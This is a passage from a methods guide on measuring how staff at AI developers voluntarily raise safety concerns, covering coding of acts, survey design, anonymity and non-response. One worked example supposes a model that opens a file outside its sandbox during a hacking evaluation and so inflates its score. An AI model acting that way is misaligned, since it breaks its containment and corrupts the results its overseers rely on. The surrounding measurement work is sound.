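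Having rules and reporting channels also doesn't guarantee that staff can use them easily or safely. *Preparing Fermilab to Carry Out the P5 Plan* (2024), by an anonymous group of past and present staff at the American particle physics laboratory, discusses the laboratory's formal system for reporting concerns. It also alleges that managers threatened employees who complained about people firing rifles at high-voltage equipment on the site. The director responded to an earlier version by saying that some of its assertions were inaccurate and that the laboratory's operator had long been working to address others. The group is openly hostile to management, so its claims should be treated only as allegations. They still illustrate why an assessor should not assume that a required action is easy. If site rules required staff to report gunfire, the employees who complained were following the rules,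 and by the group's account managers threatened them for it.

### What software and AI staff do with concerns

Two interview studies from 2023 describe what technical staff do when something troubles them. Neither focused on frontier AI developers, and both covered ethics in general, not just safety.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It’s about power*, surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to contribute to, and deliberately left "ethical" undefined. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

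The concerns ranged from a single bug to the existence of an industry, and the wider ones were harder to resolve. One engineer raised a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes when crane accidents were in the news, and the company investigated and found a data-entry error. He also objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed adding a "check further" result for properties near a boundary. The client did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he decided to quit. He spoke up both times, but an assessor who counted only the concerns that led to a fix would credit him with one act. Another interviewee, at a payday lender, thought he could not raise his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

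Some people disguised their concerns. A machine-learning researcher was worried about a project on facial identification (working out who is in a picture). He got it changed to facial verification (checking whether two pictures show the same person) by arguing that the team was too short of staff for the harder task. An assessor who searched the company's messages for "ethics" or "safety" would have missed this.

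In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found the same tactic among people whose job was ethics. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may be missing those with the most to lose.

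Colleagues were mostly friendly to these ethics workers but had little reason to do what they asked. Launch deadlines took priority, and companies rewarded staff for improving metrics such as revenue and monthly users. The benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade people, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had no authority to require anything and had to find allies and persuade people. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers at large firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

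Neither study can show how common any of this is, and Widder and colleagues state that their volunteers came forward because they had concerns. Evidence on prevalence comes from a 2024 survey of 421 developers, which researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, and that most would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. Regret can come long after anyone could have acted, so the regret figure doesn't measure how many developers stayed silent.

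A lack of concrete guidelines seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of awareness. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models and surveyed 86. Most knew about the safety problems, but what they did about them varied widely from one developer to the next. Gao and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of guidelines.

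### Hard cases

A safety researcher's experiments are paid work, so they are not discretionary. But the people who care most about safety should still be able to score, so an assessor should compare each act with the person's particular assignment rather than with safety work in general. If a researcher who studies the inner workings of models notices that too many people can download the weights and presses the security team to fix it, that goes beyond the assignment, even though both tasks are about safety. Safety staff also differ in how proactive they are within their assignments. One may run the planned tests while another invents a test for a failure nobody had thought of. An assessor can compare safety staff with one another on this, but shouldn't add it to the discretionary count.

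*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people whose work touched on the potential harms of AI systems. Some described dedicated safety teams, while others said their organisation expected every employee to analyse hazards. A general expectation like that should count as a duty only if a coder can say what would breach it. "Safety is everyone's responsibility" does not settle whether a given engineer had to write to the security team on a particular occasion. The expectation may also not apply to everyone in practice. One interviewee's team usually left a designer out of its hazard discussions because he did not have "AI" in his title.

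A coder can classify staff who write the first rule in an area by what was required of them on the date of the act. If a researcher drafts a rule for testing agents with internet access without being assigned to, the drafting is discretionary. Colleagues who follow the rule a month later are complying. If the company had asked the researcher to draft a policy, the drafting was an assigned duty, although doing it well may still have taken initiative.

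The same dating rule covers voluntary acts that later become duties, so the discretionary count can fall when safety improves. If engineers voluntarily check 30 sandboxes a month, and the company then makes the check compulsory and the number rises to 100, the discretionary count falls from 30 to zero. An assessor should therefore publish the voluntary and compulsory counts side by side and mark the date when the rule changed. The assessor should also note any rewards. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about actually happened. A bonus doesn't turn a warning into a duty, but it is another possible reason for giving one.

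Refusing a task is the oddest case, because the person does less than the job requires. Under the definition used here, a refusal for safety reasons is still discretionary, since no rule required it, but the coder should flag it as contrary to an instruction. Widder and colleagues describe several forms of refusal. An engineer on hospital software told a manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and management reconsidered. Others asked to move to a different project, which eased their consciences, but the original project continued without them. One person who had to build a way around spam filters secretly did a bad job on purpose.

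An employee who openly refuses work alerts the company to a hazard, so the refusal can also count as safety voice. Deliberately doing poor work in secret alerts nobody, and an outsider can't distinguish it from laziness, so it is better to list it separately and leave it out of any total. Where a policy permits refusal, as at one respondent's company that let anybody decline military projects, refusing is still voluntary but much less risky for the employee. Elsewhere the risk can be considerable, even for people with good motives. *Reconstructing Constructive Deviance* cites a 2012 study in which people who broke rules for others' benefit could receive worse evaluations from supervisors and coworkers.

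### A coding procedure

For each act, the assessor fills in five fields:

1. **Written duty.** Copy the rule, job description or assignment in force on that date, or write "none found".
2. **Team's expectation.** Ask the person and the team lead separately whether colleagues would have expected the act, and keep both answers.
3. **The act.** Describe in a sentence or two what the person did and whom they told. Leave out how things ended.
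4. **Cost to the person.** Note the time spent, any delay to their own work, conflict with a manager, and any risk to their job or visa.
5. **Safety purpose.** Name the harm the person was trying to prevent and who would have suffered it, with evidence from the time if there is any.

Two coders then code the records independently. If an act had no safety purpose, they drop it. If a written duty or assignment required it, they label it "required". Otherwise they label it "discretionary" and use the second field to mark it "expected" or "unexpected". If the answers in that field conflict, they label the act only "discretionary" and note the conflict. If the record has too little information to decide, they use "cannot tell", and the assessor publishes how often they used that label.

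The classification ignores how much effort or sacrifice an act required. Effort and sacrifice still matter for interpretation, because a two-minute message and a warning that delays one's own launch are very different evidence about a person or a workplace. The classification also ignores the outcome, to guard against hindsight bias. A coder who knows that a strange log preceded a break-in will find it hard to believe that nobody had a duty to report it.

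The assessor needs to decide in advance which purposes count as safety. Gao and colleagues redirected interviewees who brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing humans. That may suit a study of people who build apps, but at a frontier developer it would exclude some of the most important concerns.

Agreement should go into the results as a number. The simple percentage can mislead when one label is rare. Two coders who each called 5 per cent of acts discretionary completely at random would still agree about 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

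κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of acts on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they classify 200 acts. Both call 100 of them required and both call 70 discretionary, so pₒ is 170 ÷ 200, or 0.85. In total, one coder calls 120 acts required and the other calls 110 required, so pₑ is (0.60 × 0.55) + (0.40 × 0.45), or 0.51. Kappa is then 0.34 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.69, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

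The coders can discuss the remaining 30 acts only after the assessor has calculated kappa. Widder and colleagues' two coders negotiated disagreements as they sorted survey answers, which is a sensible way to develop categories but leaves no independent judgements to compare. Two coders is also a minimum, and adding more can make the ratings more reliable. When Griffin and colleagues had four raters judge how proactive work units were, reliability was 0.62 for a single rater and 0.86 for the average of all four. By the standard formula, the average of two such raters would reach about 0.77. If most disagreements concern the written duty, the cause may be that the company's duties are unclear rather than that the coders are incompetent, and that lack of clarity is itself worth reporting.

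### The six kinds in AI work

The six kinds of safety citizenship that Hofmann and colleagues identified need to be adapted to AI research before coders can use them. Each example in the table below is discretionary, and the last column gives a change that would make it required.

| Kind | Stage | Example | What would make it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Training | A researcher helps someone on another project set up monitoring for a risky run | A manager assigned the researcher to that run |
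| Stewardship | Deployment | An engineer takes over from an exhausted colleague who is about to change a safety filter | The engineer was on call as backup |
| Whistleblowing | Evaluation | An engineer reports that a teammate deleted failed runs from a safety test | A conduct policy obliges staff to report this |
| Civic virtue | Training | A researcher reads the new version of the company's safety framework and goes to an optional talk on it | The company made both compulsory |
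| Voice | Training | Someone asks in a planning meeting what happens if the agents get onto the internet | The person was the meeting's risk reviewer |
| Initiating change | Deployment | An engineer builds an automatic cut-off for unusual behaviour and argues for adopting it | The cut-off was on the engineer's task list |

Stewardship is the hardest category to apply to AI developers, because its original definition is protecting fellow crew members. Researchers could widen the definition to include users and the public, but their results would no longer be comparable with published ones.

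### One report, three people

Suppose a model scores far above its usual level in an evaluation of hacking ability, and the log shows that it opened a file outside its sandbox. Somebody writes to the evaluation and security teams to say that the run looks invalid and the sandbox may be leaking. Whether this message counts as discretionary safety behaviour depends on who sends it.

| | Capabilities researcher | Evaluation engineer | Safety lead |
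|---|---|---|---|
| Written duty | Improve the model's coding | Run the tests and publish the scores | Review results and escalate anomalies |
| Team's expectation | None; others read the logs | Engineers mention odd runs | Same as the written duty |
| Cost | Casts doubt on the researcher's own best result | About an hour | Very little |
| Safety purpose | Stop a leak from the sandbox | Stop a leak from the sandbox | Stop a leak from the sandbox |
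| Classification | Discretionary, unexpected | Discretionary, expected | Required |

If all three people sent the message, a plain count would show three reports, but only two would be discretionary. The researcher's would be the best evidence of a healthy culture, because sending it went against the researcher's own interest and hardly anyone would have noticed its absence. A message from the safety lead would be less informative than silence, which would be a breach of duty.

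Small changes in the facts would change these classifications. If a company-wide rule required reporting, all three messages would count as compliance, though the researcher would sacrifice just as much by sending one. If the engineer's duty were to publish "valid" scores, coders could reasonably disagree about whether that duty included reporting an invalid run. If the safety lead then spent a week persuading an unrelated division to check its own sandboxes, that would be discretionary. The coders classify acts, so one person can appear under several labels.

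### When voluntary work puts the risk on individuals

Ali and colleagues object to relying on voluntary effort at all. When a company has no process for stopping a harmful launch, somebody has to object personally and risk their career. One of their interviewees left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to have to blow the whistle and saw no protection for himself. Interviewees thought the burden fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger obligation to speak. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist at Google. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired her while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of ever larger language models.

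Widder and colleagues found in interviews that people with dependants or debts, and those whose visas depended on their jobs, felt less able to act. One engineer they interviewed was so distressed by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work.

A developer could get a high discretionary score by assigning nobody to safety and letting conscientious employees do the work to their own detriment. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as a good sign.

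The most direct response is to turn the voluntary work into somebody's job. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required impact assessments at the start of a project and sent "sensitive" uses to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this, and others pointed to privacy and security reviews as models. But formal tools can narrow what people feel free to criticise. *Power and Play* describes earlier work suggesting that checklists can make any concern outside the list seem illegitimate. Formal review also reduces the need for volunteers without removing it, since even privacy and security depend on individual champions inside software teams despite their procedures, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge.

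Regulation would give executives a reason to listen and staff a standard to cite, though interviewees worried about rules that fit some companies badly. Whistleblower protection makes speaking up less risky but leaves it voluntary. Collective action spreads the risk among employees, and one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought managers take an ultimatum more seriously when they might lose many employees at once. It is also hard to organise, and the only interviewee who raised unionisation had tried to organise a union alone.

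These replies are reasons to publish the cost field next to the count, not to stop counting. If most of a developer's discretionary acts involve little personal sacrifice, people are probably speaking up because it is easy. If many involve a large sacrifice and the same few people keep making it, the company is using volunteers in place of a process, and a rising count should worry the assessor.

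## Asking staff through surveys

Asking staff is the easiest way to find acts for the coding procedure. A survey can also reveal things that leave no record, such as a concern somebody decided not to mention. It misses hazards that nobody noticed, and its results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Choosing the behaviour and the recall period

Hospitals already use a questionnaire close to what an AI developer needs. Richard, Pfeiffer and Schwappach developed the Speaking Up About Patient Safety Questionnaire in Switzerland. Eleven of its questions cover the respondent's previous four weeks: three on how often they had a safety concern, four on how often they kept quiet and four on how often they spoke up. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* lists the answer options, which define "sometimes" as 3–5 times and "often" as 6–10 times. These definitions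 make different people's answers easier to compare.

The three sets of questions need separate scores. *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior* keeps them apart because they measure distinct things. A speaking-up score alone doesn't distinguish someone who raised three concerns and withheld seven from someone who raised three and withheld none.

Software research supports this. *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar, 2023) describes a planned survey of voice and silence in software teams. A later study by Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues found that psychological safety was more strongly related to staying silent less than to speaking up more, according to *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* (Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi, 2025). A team's psychological safety score is therefore a poor substitute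 for asking its members what they did.

People can usually remember small events from the past four weeks, but few respondents will have done anything rare in that time, such as bypassing a manager to raise a concern with someone more senior. For rare acts, a developer could ask about the past year and accept less accurate answers.

Asking staff only about the last time they noticed something worrying is a simpler way to measure how often they speak up. Dividing the speaking-up score by the concern score does not give a rate, because one concern can lead to several conversations. Suppose 240 people answer, 80 of them noticed something worrying in the past four weeks, and 48 of those told someone who could act. The rate is 48 ÷ 80, or 60 per cent. Dividing by all 240 would give 20 per cent and make a group with few hazards look silent. With this method, a person who saw ten hazards still counts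 only once, and people may find it easier to recall the times they acted.

### Adapting existing questions

Hofmann and colleagues' 27 items on safety citizenship are an obvious starting point, but researchers have used them with two different answer scales. In *Returning the Favor?*, respondents rated acts such as "Trying to improve safety procedures" from "part of my job" to "definitely above and beyond my job", which measures how people define their role. *The Role of Work Engagement*, a study of coal miners, summed the same kind of answers to measure safety citizenship behaviour. But a miner can consider all 27 acts above and beyond the job and never do any of them. Higher scores may even indicate less of the behaviour, since Hofmann and colleagues found that people who see these acts as part of their job do more of them. To measure behaviour, an assessor should use the other scale, which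 runs from "never" to "frequently".

Some items don't apply to research. *The influence of corporate social responsibility on safety behavior* used a Neal and Griffin item, "I use all the necessary safety equipment to do my job", to measure compliance. An AI researcher would have to guess what that meant. Each item should have a "does not apply" option separate from "never", and an assessor should replace any item that many people mark "does not apply".

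Rewording can also make questions overlap when they should measure different things. *Safety outcomes for incident responders operating on high speed roads* adapted Neal and Griffin's scales for people who attend road incidents. One of the adapted motivation items, "I promote safety when attending an incident on a high-speed road", describes conduct, as the participation scale does.

Most researchers who measure psychological safety start from the scale in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999). *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte et al., 2025) reviewed 28 software studies and found that most used Edmondson's concept and questionnaire. Edmondson observed eight team meetings and held 17 interviews at an office-furniture manufacturer, then wrote the items partly from what employees had said. The scale has seven statements about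 the respondent's team. Four are positive, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and three are negative, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". An assessor reverses the scores of the negative statements before averaging. Mixing positive and negative statements reduces the effect of respondents who agree with everything.

Edmondson used "risk" to mean interpersonal risk, such as admitting an error, but a researcher at an AI developer could take it to mean gambling on an untested training method. A team that was careless about its sandboxes might then score well. Code review complicates the item about bringing up problems. As Santana and colleagues explain, software staff routinely submit their decisions to colleagues for approval, and the criticism often stays in the project's history. Someone who readily questions a result over lunch may be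 reluctant to do so in a permanent written review, so it is worth asking about the two separately.

Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2025) is a useful example of how to adapt the items. In the item "it is difficult to speak up if I perceive a problem with patient care," an AI developer could replace "patient care" with "a model or an evaluation". However, three of Duke Health's items come from an established safety-climate scale, so a comparison of safety climate with psychological safety should not include them in both scores.

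### Three weak questions and better ones

Many published survey items collect general opinions. *The Influence Mechanism of Political Skill on Safety Voice Behavior* measured safety voice with items such as "I can make suggestions to improve work safety". *The Role of Organizational Support in Non-Technical Dimensions of Safety* measured organisational support with "employees are encouraged to voice their safety concerns". The corporate responsibility study measured participation with "I voluntarily carry out tasks or activities that help to improve workplace safety". These items may be adequate for comparing broad attitudes, but they don't establish what anybody did.

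| Weak item | What is wrong with it | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "I can make suggestions to improve work safety" | Someone who could speak but never does can agree | "Think of the last time in the past four weeks that you noticed something in a model, run or system that could cause harm. Whom did you tell?" |
| "Employees are encouraged to voice their safety concerns" | It covers everyone in general, and a slogan on a wall might justify agreeing | "Think of the last time in the past four weeks that somebody raised a possible harm in a meeting you attended. What did the most senior person there do?" |
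| "I voluntarily carry out tasks or activities that help to improve workplace safety" | Researchers may think of fire drills, and people differ on what is voluntary | "What was the last thing you did in the past four weeks to make a model or system safer? Had anyone assigned it to you?" |

Every better version needs an option for "nothing like this happened", distinct from "I told nobody". The second version measures safety listening, which a question about the respondent's own conduct would not measure. Coders can classify answers to the third version with the procedure for discretionary acts, but written answers take longer to process and may identify the writer.

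People who told nobody should be asked why. Earlier research can supply some of the answer options. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026) reviewed the barriers found in software research and placed 12 papers under silence and withholding and six under hierarchy and blame. The options should also include "I wasn't sure it was a real problem."

### Testing the wording

Before sending the survey out, the assessor should test it on perhaps a dozen employees who do different kinds of work. They answer each question aloud, explain what they took it to mean and describe the incident they had in mind. This matters because people do not always think of a concern as a "safety" concern. One researcher told Widder and colleagues that he had changed a facial-identification project by arguing about staffing. He might answer "no" to a question about raising safety concerns, so the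 better versions of the question refer to possible harm.

Researchers who adapted the hospital questionnaire tested their versions in several ways. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a study of healthcare students in Ibero-American countries, three researchers separately translated the new version back into the original language to find changes of meaning (back-translation). Five students from each country then checked that the questions made sense. For *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, researchers gave the questionnaire to 100 students and looked for missing answers and ceiling effects, where nearly everybody picks the top option. This kind of trial will reveal questions that people skip, but it won't reveal a question that everyone misunderstands but still answers.

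### Whom to ask, and how to protect them

A developer with a few hundred staff can survey all of them, while a larger one can draw a random sample from the payroll. Either way, the list should include contractors who work on models. Surveying people who recently left is also worthwhile, since they may include some of those with the strongest concerns.

Anonymity is difficult when an assessor wants to compare teams, because the assessor has to know each respondent's team. Edmondson marked the questionnaires by team but not by individual. Most respondents put theirs in sealed envelopes, which company staff collected and posted to her. Of 496 people, 427 (86 per cent) answered.

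A team label can be enough to identify someone in a small group. Many companies withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as five, but people can get around this by subtraction. If a department of ten averages 3.7 and a team of nine within it averages 4.0, the tenth person must have answered 1, because 37 − 36 = 1. The assessor therefore has to check every combination of published groups as well as the size of each group. Unanimous results also reveal individual answers. If all six members of a team report that their manager discourages bad news, the manager knows what each of them answered. In such cases it's safer to merge teams or publish only a company-wide figure.

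Written comments need editing too. In the medical-student study, researchers deleted the names of people and units. At an AI developer, the name of a model or the date of a run could be just as revealing.

Randomised response protects people even from the assessor. Each person privately rolls a die before answering "Did you keep a concern to yourself in the past four weeks?" On a 1 they answer yes and on a 6 they answer no, whatever the truth. On any other number they answer honestly. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the assessor can still estimate the true share:

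true share = (observed share − 1/6) ÷ (4/6)

If 40 per cent answer yes, the estimate is 35 per cent. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 240 respondents, the usual margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to about 9. Respondents also have to understand the method and trust it.

### Checking whether the questions belong together

*Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that organisations have plenty of assessment tools to choose from, but many are poorly validated. An adapted questionnaire needs to be validated again, even if the original was validated.

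Reliability is the usual starting point. Cronbach's alpha estimates how consistently a set of items measures something. When the items vary to a similar degree, it is approximately

α = k r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is their average correlation with one another. Edmondson's seven items had an alpha of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.4. The three behaviour scales of the hospital questionnaire originally had alphas of 0.73 for concerns, 0.76 for withholding and 0.85 for speaking up. *Cluster of Speaking-Up Behavior in Clinical Nurses* reports 0.80, 0.86 and 0.87 in a later sample.

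A higher alpha is not always better, because alpha rises with the number of items and when items repeat each other. *Returning the Favor?* reports an alpha of 0.98 for the full 27-item role-definition scale, which implies an average correlation of about 0.64 between items. An assessor could probably cut many of those items and lose little. Alpha is also less suitable for a list of separate acts. Someone who helped a colleague last month may have had no reason to report anybody, so a low correlation between those two questions would not mean that either was bad.

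The next check is whether the items group as intended. Duke Health's confirmatory factor analysis gave a CFI of 0.97 and an RMSEA of 0.08, a decent fit. Edmondson analysed the psychological safety items together with items on learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, and found two distinct factors that matched the two scales. Without a result like that, the scales could correlate because they measure the same thing. An AI developer with 60 respondents has too few to test a 27-item questionnaire this way, and would do better to use a short published scale unchanged than to work out a new grouping of items from its own data.

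### When a team average means something

Psychological safety is supposed to be a shared team belief, so a team average makes sense only if members answer more like one another than like people in other teams. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in answers lies between teams. At 0, teammates' answers are no more alike than those of people in different teams, and at 1 they are identical. Edmondson found an ICC of 0.39 for psychological safety, compared with 0.03 for people's own motivation, which teammates aren't expected to share.

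The ICC also indicates how reliable a team's average is:

reliability of the average = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Here n is the number of people who answered. With an ICC of 0.39, the average of four people's answers has a reliability of 0.72, and the average of eight has 0.84. If the ICC were only 0.10, the average of four would have a reliability of 0.31, and differences in team rankings would mostly reflect noise.

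A satisfactory ICC across the company doesn't guarantee agreement in any one team. If a team of four answers 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average of 3 looks mediocre, but half the team may be afraid, perhaps the people whose visas depend on the job. An assessor should look at the spread of answers as well as the average, and publish the spread where that would not identify anyone.

### Whether people describe themselves too kindly

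Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. Few people like to admit that they saw a hazard and said nothing. Anonymity helps reduce this bias, as does asking about one occasion, because it is harder to invent an incident than to agree with a flattering statement. Neutral wording, such as "Whom, if anyone, did you tell?", also helps by making it easier to answer "nobody".

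Another remedy is to have supervisors or coworkers rate employees too. *A meta-analytic comparison of self-reported and other-reported organizational citizenship behavior* (Carpenter, Houston and Berry, 2014) pooled studies that collected both kinds of rating. On average, employees rated their own citizenship only slightly differently from how others rated it, which is evidence against gross exaggeration. But the two sets of ratings correlated only moderately, and self-ratings matched supervisors' ratings better than coworkers'. Ratings by others mostly added very little to what self-ratings already explained, except when the behaviour being explained, such as task performance, had also been rated by other people.

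Two raters can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about individual employees. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis of overall job performance rather than citizenship, found a correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings across 115 samples and 37,752 people. Correcting for measurement error raised it to 0.34. Self-reports may therefore be good enough to estimate how common an act is across a company, but an assessor should not use them to single out people for praise or blame.

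These findings apply less well to silence. A supervisor can confirm that an employee helped a colleague but usually can't know about a concern that nobody mentioned. Outside raters also miss some voluntary acts, and Carpenter and colleagues note that an employee may help some colleagues and not others. Often only the employee knows that they stayed silent, so giving them privacy is a better remedy than adding a second rater.

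Carpenter and colleagues also found that self-ratings and ratings by others matched better when people rated their agreement with statements than when they rated frequency, and when the scale had no reverse-worded items. *Research on the Relationship Between Safety Leadership, Safety Attitude and Safety Citizenship*, a study of railway employees, included reversed items to discourage careless answering and changed "I" to "he" in the citizenship items so that team leaders could rate their staff. An assessor who plans to compare two raters should probably use few reversed items. Agreement scales are harder to recommend, because two people can share a vague good impression of somebody without either knowing how often that person spoke up.

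### When one person reports both cause and effect

Surveys that ask the same people about a supposed cause and its supposed effect, as Griffin and Neal's did, can inflate the correlation between the two, especially when people answer all the questions in one sitting. Researchers call this common-method bias.

Edmondson's data give an idea of how much this can matter. Team members rated their own learning behaviour, and so did two or three managers outside each team who received its work. Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with the members' ratings (64 per cent of the variation) but at 0.60 with the outsiders' (36 per cent). The difference may not all be bias, since outsiders do not see everything a team does. A correlation of 0.60 with an independent source is still strong evidence of a real relation.

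Sesari and colleagues found a sharper contrast between reported and recorded interactions. They surveyed 57 contributors to open-source software, where volunteers and employees propose changes and others review them. All nine kinds of interaction that contributors reported on were positively related to psychological safety. The researchers also built an index of similar interactions from 60,685 proposed changes in 26 projects, but it was not significantly related to the survey's psychological safety scores. Common-method bias, the small sample, or an index that fails to capture what people experience could explain the difference.

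The best remedy is to measure the cause and the effect using different sources, for example by comparing surveyed climate with company records of what people did. Measuring them at different times also helps. The corporate responsibility study measured psychological safety first and safety behaviour later, which reduces the influence of a passing mood but not of a cheerful temperament. In larger teams, an assessor can randomly assign half the members to describe the climate and the other half to report their own behaviour, then compare the averages across teams.

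Many researchers, including Edmondson, instead run Harman's one-factor test, a statistical check for a single factor that dominates all the answers. Failing the test is a bad sign, but passing it is only weak reassurance, because moderate bias can inflate a correlation without producing a dominant factor.

### The people who don't answer

Suppose an AI developer with 400 staff asks whether they can raise safety concerns. Sixty per cent answer, and 82 per cent of those agree that they can. That is 240 people, of whom about 197 agree. If none of the 160 who stayed away would have agreed, the true share is 197 ÷ 400, or about 49 per cent. If all of them would have agreed, it is 357 ÷ 400, or about 89 per cent. In general:

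lowest possible share = response rate × share who agree

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

The company invited everyone, so this uncertainty comes entirely from the employees who did not reply, whereas an ordinary margin of error describes chance variation in a random sample. The extremes are unlikely, but there is reason to suspect the true figure is below 82 per cent, because people who fear retaliation may also distrust the survey. If non-respondents were half as likely to agree as respondents, the true share would be about 66 per cent. However, busy and contented people also ignore surveys, so the true figure may not be lower.

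The most effective remedy is a higher response rate. With Edmondson's response rate of 86 per cent, the same result would put the true share between about 71 and 85 per cent. A developer that cannot get most of its staff to reply might do better to draw 100 of the 400 at random and keep following up with them. If 90 replied and 82 per cent of them agreed, the possible range would be roughly 67 to 90 per cent, including the usual margin for sampling error, compared with 49 to 89 per cent from the larger survey. However, 90 replies would be too few for results by team.

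Assessors often try to correct for missing replies by giving more weight to answers from departments where few people replied. This corrects for differences between departments, but not for differences between colleagues in the same department who did and did not feel safe replying. It would be more informative to have an outside interviewer follow up with a small random sample of the people who did not reply. At the least, the assessor should publish the response rate beside every percentage.

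### Surveys of people who work on AI

Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a government-commissioned report that described significant worries among staff at leading AI companies. This is useful history, but it does not show how many people acted on their worries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that they were mostly not concerned about an existential threat. General opinions about AI do not show how people act either, since a researcher may report a leaking sandbox or stay silent whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

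The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI employees, developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes and an optional extension about ten. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and the channels for disclosing them. As of June 2026, AIWI had promised a report on the survey's website but had not posted any results there.

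AIWI checks where respondents work without asking for their names. How they reach the survey gives a first indication, and the survey includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI also watches for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and afterwards removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith. These checks should stop most casual impostors, but a former employee could probably pass them.

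The privacy measures are fairly strong. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and AIWI recommends using a personal device and network. It stores any contact details separately from the answers. However, AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" while also describing how it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two may be compatible if that metadata cannot identify anyone, but an employee worried about being identified might reasonably want an explanation.

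The survey's main statistical weakness is self-selection. People who respond to a whistleblowing organisation may have more concerns than their colleagues, or be more willing to discuss them. Anybody eligible can take part, so there is no list of invited people from which to calculate a response rate. The results could be very informative about which barriers exist and how people experience them, but much less so about how common those barriers are. AIWI does not intend to compare or rank companies, which is sensible given this design.

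*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 82 per cent of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency, a communications agency, had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. For 54 per cent, this had happened more than once. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was cited by 42 per cent, and fear of losing equity by 40 per cent.

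Mousicos's summary of the findings does not give the number of respondents or define "AI worker", a term that could cover both researchers at frontier developers and people who add chatbots to shopping sites. Readers cannot generalise the 82 per cent to any particular workforce without knowing who could take part and how the agency found them. The agency also works in communications and benefits from a striking headline, which is no evidence that the figure is wrong but is a good reason to ask for the questionnaire and the method.

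The question was broader than the headline. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. The reported result also has no recall period. If every worker had a 5 per cent chance of holding back in any given month, after three years about 84 per cent would have done so at least once and about 54 per cent in more than one month, which is very close to what the agency found. The poll is therefore compatible with people raising most of their concerns and holding one back every year or two, though other patterns would fit too, including a minority who hold back constantly.

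The poll suggests that some people who work with AI have kept quiet for fear of harming their careers, which fits what Widder and colleagues heard in interviews. It cannot show how often staff at a frontier developer keep quiet about safety, or whether they do so more often than nurses or engineers. An assessor can still use its two leading reasons as answer options, because a questionnaire written for nurses is unlikely to list unvested shares as a reason for keeping quiet.

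## Counting what staff did from company records

Company records don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. If a researcher messaged a colleague in March asking them to stop a training run, the message and its date are probably still there in December. But records cover only what somebody wrote down and the company kept, and they rarely show why a person acted.

An AI developer is likely to hold five kinds of trace:

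| Trace | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Report to an internal channel, such as a safety mailbox | The date, the hazard and the company's reply | Concerns that people settled by talking, and those of people who distrust the channel |
| Objection in a launch review | Who objected, to what, and whether the launch changed | Objections that people made aloud before the meeting, and the views of anyone not invited |
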